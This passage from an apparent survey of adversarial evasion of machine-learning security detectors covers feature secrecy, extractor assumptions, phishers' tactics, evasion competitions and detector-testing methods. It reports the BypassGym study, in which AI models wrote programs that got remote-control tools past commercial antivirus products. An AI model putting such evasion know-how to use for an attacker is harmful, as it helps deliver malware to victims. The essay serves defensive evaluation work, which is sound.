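where G is accuracy on ordinary data, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs, and λ sets the balance between them. Their software adds or removes one feature at a time, retrains the classifier and simulates attacks to estimate S.

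In tests on spam with up to 500 words as features, filters built this way caught significantly more altered spam than filters with ordinary feature selection, and about as much unaltered spam, at a false-positive rate of 1%. But a spammer who knew the selected words could still evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even without access to the filter.

The improvement was less consistent for PDFs, where the simulated attacker could only add keywords. The method mainly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can't remove these keywords has difficulty matching their low counts in benign files, which is the same asymmetry that monotone classifiers use.

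Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea behind Sec-SVM, that spreading a classifier's weight evenly over many features makes it harder to evade. Across 200 linear classifiers, they found almost no correlation between how evenly the weight was spread and the number of changes an attacker needed.

### Keeping the choice of features secret

A designer can also choose features at random and keep the choice secret. Chen, Tondi and colleagues tried this in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018), using detectors that recognise whether someone has smoothed a photograph with a filter or altered its contrast. The attacker knew the full set of 686 features, the training data and the type of classifier, but not which features the detector used.

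Attacks on the pixels always defeated the detectors that used all 686 features. Attacks aimed at the full detector also got 36–55% of images with altered contrast, and 29–59% of smoothed ones, past detectors that used 20 random features. The higher figures come from attacks that pushed the images further past the threshold. Without an attack, the 20-feature detectors missed at most 1.3% of altered images.

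An attacker who knows about the defence can train many classifiers on random subsets and attack their average. Chen and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 classifiers, altering feature vectors rather than pixels. They found this attack about as effective as attacking the full detector, so the secret still gave some protection.

The method works because almost any 20 of these image features contain enough information. Malware features may not be as interchangeable. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker couldn't submit images to the detector and see the verdicts. In the port-scan experiments, where the attacker did see verdicts, hiding the features gave no reliable protection.

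### What the guarantees assume about the extractor

The proof for monotone classifiers assumes that φ(z) ≤ φ(z′), which depends on how the extraction software behaves. The inequality can be false even when the attacker only adds content and every feature is a simple count. Content added near the beginning of a file can push the malicious part past a size limit like MalConv's. If a sandbox records five minutes of activity, an added delay can postpone a program's actions until after the recording ends. An added object might also make a parser stop early and miss everything after it.

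*More Is Never Less* explicitly requires that every feature of the original app still be present after the attack and that the attacker be unable to alter the extractor. Packing and encryption can break this condition by hiding features even though the corresponding functions remain in the program. Incer and colleagues' classifier also gets features such as file operations and registry changes from a sandbox, so malware that stops running when it recognises the sandbox will lack many of them.

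ERDALT depends on the extractor in the same way, because it learns how attacks change one particular extractor's output. If an update changes how the parser counts something, the old list of δs may no longer be complete. Choosing features carefully or secretly doesn't help if the parser never finds the malicious content.

Smoothing over raw bytes depends less on extraction because it has no parser for an attacker to exploit. Its certificate still holds only if nobody tampers with the detector or predicts its random deletions. The certificate also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, so it doesn't help with malware the detector already missed.

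Failed extraction is especially harmful for a monotone classifier. If no feature can be negative and the extractor returns all zeros because it finds nothing, the classifier must give the file its lowest possible score. A designer can add a feature that becomes 1 when the parser reports an error, but many misreadings cause no error.

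## How often do real attackers do this, and how should detectors be tested?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, often with access to the detector's scores and weeks to spend. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals do anything similar. Two of the team, Apruzzese and Pierazzi, had published such attacks themselves. At a seminar in 2022, people from industry had told academics that "real attackers guess". The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of an attack that used a classifier's gradient.

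### What phishers did to a commercial detector

The team then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which analysts had to check by hand. (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives the number as 4,600. NIST is the US standards agency.) The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the team identified 100 pages that phishers seemed to have altered to evade detection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the phishers used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. These methods are decades old and require no knowledge of the neural network.

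The 100 pages can't be used to estimate how common successful gradient attacks are, because the team only found pages that the detector had sent to analysts. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind, which blocks pages that closely resemble a known brand's site, treats pages with little resemblance as benign, and sends only those in between to analysts. An attacker using gradients would aim to alter a page enough for the detector to treat it as benign, and if that worked, analysts would never see the page. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers may be using gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

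Their second case study, Facebook's spam detector, suggests another reason attackers might not bother. The detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many test messages, and few messages reach the deep learning in the last layer. Spammers also get no immediate verdict and may not know a classifier is involved.

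Suppose s₁ is the chance that a spam message passes the first layer, s₂ the chance that it passes the second after passing the first, and so on. Then

chance of passing all four = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

If spam has a 30% chance of getting past each of four layers, only 0.8% gets through them all, although a study of the last layer alone would report 30%. But each layer's chance is conditional on the spam having passed the earlier layers, and it may not stay at 30%. For example, if several layers use the same parser, one file that the parser misreads could get past all of those layers.

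Most research ignores the other layers and the money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Seventy-eight of the 88 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about network intrusion detectors. It argues that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or submit queries to it, and that simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real incidents, so it doesn't add independent evidence on that point.

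Nasr and colleagues agree that calculating an attack is rarely the easiest option, but Gmail's file-type model is an exception because Google had published an exact copy of it, which made the calculation straightforward. How rare gradient attacks are therefore depends partly on what defenders publish.

### Simple tactics can still shape features

A phisher can change the features that a visual detector extracts by blurring a logo, without calculating anything. The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues therefore weakens the case for preparing for elaborate attacks much more than it weakens the case for dropping the assumption of ideal extraction.

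Phishing emails from 2024 support this distinction. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied 5,181 messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. Employees reported the messages, and experts confirmed they were malicious. About 30% led to a working page with a fake login form. Half contained no link or other web content, and typically tried to start a conversation that would lead to fraud. Only five led to a file download.

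The attackers' methods undermined several of the assumptions behind ideal extraction:

| What the attackers did | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Used QR codes that some email filters couldn't read correctly but phones could | Same reading |
| Put the link in an image, where a text-based filter wouldn't find it | Full view |
| Showed automated scanners a harmless page and human visitors the phishing page | Same environment |
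| Registered web addresses weeks in advance, because filters distrust new ones | No evasion |

The last method may have helped less than it seems. The median address was about 24 days old when the email arrived, but some security companies treat any address younger than 90 days as new. Only 102 of the 522 addresses were older than 90 days, and some of those belonged to real businesses whose websites the attackers had taken over.

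These messages can't show how often evasion succeeds, because nobody knows how many malicious emails employees failed to report. They also come from companies that train their staff to report suspicious messages.

Evasion can also lose a phisher some victims. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. The participants recognised real evasive pages, drawn from the 100 described above, more easily than ordinary phishing pages. But the researchers also made four kinds of evasive page, and three of them deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing. Only the pages with added spelling mistakes were easier to recognise. Phishers could therefore deceive more people with evasive pages than the 100 real ones suggest. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were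 probably more careful than usual. Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that their study was about phishing, and some evasive pages fooled almost all of them, including people who worked with computers.

### What evasion competitions show

Competitions let researchers observe skilled people attacking detectors without waiting for a real attack. In the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, held in 2019, entrants had to alter malware without breaking it, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). In 2020, a security specialist who was still learning about machine learning got past malware detection models by adding digital signatures to the files, according to Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*.

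In a phishing contest that followed in 2021, entrants had to change a page's HTML without changing how it looked in a browser (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, 2021). The contest is the third case study in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The ranking favored teams that sent the detector fewer queries. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and web pages rather than on attack algorithms.

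Counting queries can therefore give a misleading idea of cost. A fuller measure would be

cost = queries × price per query + hours × hourly wage

If a query costs one cent and an hour of skilled work costs $50, the 288 queries that the winners saved are worth $2.88, or less than four minutes of work. A criminal with those costs would prefer the third-placed team's approach if it saved more time than that.

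The 2022 contest used ten pages and eight models. According to one entrant's account, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, a page scored a point when it still looked exactly the same and a model gave it a phishing score of no more than 0.10. Entrants could test their pages through an online service, which Facebook's spammers don't have. The rule limited the phishing score rather than the false-alarm rate, so a team's points can't be converted into the detection rate a company would see. The contests are good evidence that people can evade a classifier without mathematics, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone evades a complete system.

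### Do AI models make evasion cheaper?

In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, the head of AI at the security company Sophos argues that calculating an evasive file takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. AI models can now do much of the engineering needed to build such a tool.

The most direct evidence comes from *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which tested five AI models in September 2026 against six commercial security products on Windows computers. Most of the models were cheaper versions sold under names such as "Flash" and "Lite". Each model had to write a program that would start a supplied remote-control tool without the product stopping it. The model could first test its program on an unprotected computer, and it had up to ten rounds against the product. An attempt counted as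 a success only if the tool connected to the attacker's server, carried out a command and transferred files in both directions. This is a much stricter test of preserved function than checking that the altered program starts.

The models succeeded in 71 of 90 runs. For comparison, the researchers submitted the standard programs that came with the three remote-control tools, and the products stopped them in 15 of 18 cases. In the 75 runs where the standard program had failed, the models succeeded 61 times, or 81%. They beat Windows Defender in all 15 runs and Bitdefender in only five. The best model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, and its successful runs took a median of about 11 minutes.

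Two details of the test probably made it easier than a real attack. The models received a collection of known evasion methods, and without it the best model's successes fell from 17 to 13 of 18, while another's fell from 15 to 9. Yuan and colleagues also counted a run as successful if the product raised an alert but didn't stop the program, although an alert might have prompted a human analyst to investigate. The results have other limits too. Each combination of model, product and tool was run only once, and since these products combine learned classifiers with signatures and other rules, the results don't show how often a learned classifier was at fault.

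Of the 71 successful programs, 62 still worked one to four weeks later, after the products had updated. An attacker could have used them against many victims in that time.

By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reported that a model specially trained for three months evaded Defender about 8% of the time. The two tests had different rules, so the gap between 8% and 15 out of 15 doesn't measure progress precisely, but the newer models were general-purpose and needed no special training.

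Evidence from real computers is less alarming but older. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company says its products blocked all of them. Most of the others were experiments, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. But the records end in June 2025, more than a year before the *BypassGym* tests. The collection also contains only samples that somebody had already found and linked to AI.

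Cheaper attempts weaken any defence that only makes evasion less likely to succeed. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, then on average

cost of one successful attack = c / s

Suppose a better detector lowers s from 80% to 20%. If a specialist charges $2,000 per attempt, the cost of a success rises from $2,500 to $10,000, which may deter many criminals. If an AI model makes an attempt for $2, the cost rises from $2.50 to $10. The cost quadruples in both cases, but an extra $7.50 would deter few criminals.

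### Testing without ideal extraction

The studies above suggest a way to test detectors that avoids the mistakes Arp and colleagues found. The first step is to state which of the five assumptions the test relies on. A test on a public set of ready-made feature vectors, for example, normally relies on all five.

The tester should then count extraction failures, separately for malicious and benign files, and report what the detector does with those files. Suppose the extractor can read 950 of 1,000 malicious files and the classifier flags 912 of those. Leaving out the 50 unreadable files gives a true-positive rate of 96%. Over all 1,000 files, the rate is 91.2% if the mail server delivers the unreadable ones and 96.2% if it blocks them. Blocking also raises the false-positive rate. If extraction fails on 0.3% of benign files, for example, that rate could rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%. Silent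 misreadings are harder to count because they produce no error message. Finding them requires reading the files again with the victim's own software, as in the experiments with Adobe Reader.

Detectors also have to be tested where they will be used. A behavioural detector should be tested on users' computers, since Kaya and colleagues found that sandbox results overstated detection several times over. A detector behind other filters should be tested only on files that those filters let through. The test should count the malicious files that reach the user, because one component's verdict doesn't always determine whether a file is delivered.

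Test attacks should use real files that still work after being altered. The checks in *BypassGym* are a good model because they follow the attack to the attacker's server. The total should also include files that break or that the attack tool fails to build.

The simulated attacker must be able to respond to the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that one team defeated by designing an attack for each. The attacker should be free to target the parser and the time limits as well as the classifier, and to try methods the defender didn't train against.

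Testers should also report what the attacker could see. In *BypassGym*, two models each succeeded in 14 of 18 runs on their first attempt against the product. Telling them only whether they had passed or failed didn't increase that number. Telling them which checks they had failed raised it to 17 for one model and 15 for the other. Hiding those details therefore helps somewhat, but it would have stopped few of these attacks.

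Finally, the results should include the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, before and after the attack, and the money, working time and queries the attack required. Several of the earlier experiments showed that the number of changed features or bytes is a poor substitute for these last three measures.

### How this compares with NIST's taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides useful terms for describing the attacker, though it doesn't prescribe a test. It classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, and in a black-box attack, almost nothing. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues note that one common gray-box version, in which the attacker knows the features, is especially important in cybersecurity.

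Like the procedure above, the taxonomy also recommends strong adaptive attacks and notes that altered programs and network traffic must obey the rules of their formats.

The taxonomy covers extraction in much less depth. The attacker's possible powers include control over training data, the model, its source code and the objects submitted for classification, but there is no separate category for exploiting a parser's mistakes. Such an attack would presumably count as ordinary evasion, because the attacker controls the submitted file. The remedy, however, is to repair the parser, whereas the mitigations the taxonomy describes as most promising for evasion are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification of the model. SpacePhish is more precise because it separates changes to a website from interference during preprocessing.

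NIST also leaves out design and programming flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but detector tests need to cover these flaws because attackers can exploit them deliberately.

### A threat model for an attachment scanner

Suppose a company wants to test the scanner that checks its employees' email attachments. Its threat model, the statement of what the attacker can do and what the scanner must withstand, could fit in a short table:

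| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the scanner? | On the mail server, after a check for known malware and before delivery |
| What does the attacker want? | To deliver a document that runs malicious code in the company's standard software |
| What can the attacker change? | Anything in the file, as long as it still works in that software |
| What does the attacker know? | The features and type of classifier, but not the trained model itself |
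| What does the attacker see? | Whether the scanner delivers or blocks each of up to 1,000 test files |
| Which assumption does the test keep? | Untouched pipeline |
| What happens if extraction fails? | The server holds the file until a slower scanner has opened it in the company's standard software |
| How many false alarms are acceptable? | At most 10 a day among 100,000 benign documents |
| What is outside the test? | Emails without attachments, and tampering with the scanner or its training data |

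The limit of 1,000 test files comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The limit is high for this scanner because a sender who tried 1,000 variants of a malicious document would be easy to notice, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

The limit on false alarms determines how many benign documents the test needs. Ten in 100,000 is a rate of 0.01%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n documents is

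(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The company therefore needs roughly 30,000 benign documents without a single false alarm before it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000. The documents should come from the company's own mail, because a public collection may contain few of the odd spreadsheets and old templates that its employees send each other.

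A result might then read: "At a false-positive rate below 0.01%, the scanner stopped 470 of 500 working malicious documents before the attack and 350 afterwards. Extraction failed on 2% of the malicious documents and 0.3% of the benign ones. The successful attacks took a median of 400 test files and three hours of work."

The answers can also go out of date. If the scanner's maker published the trained model, as Google did with Magika, the attacker would know more than the table lists, and the company would have to repeat the test with an attacker who had an exact copy of the model.
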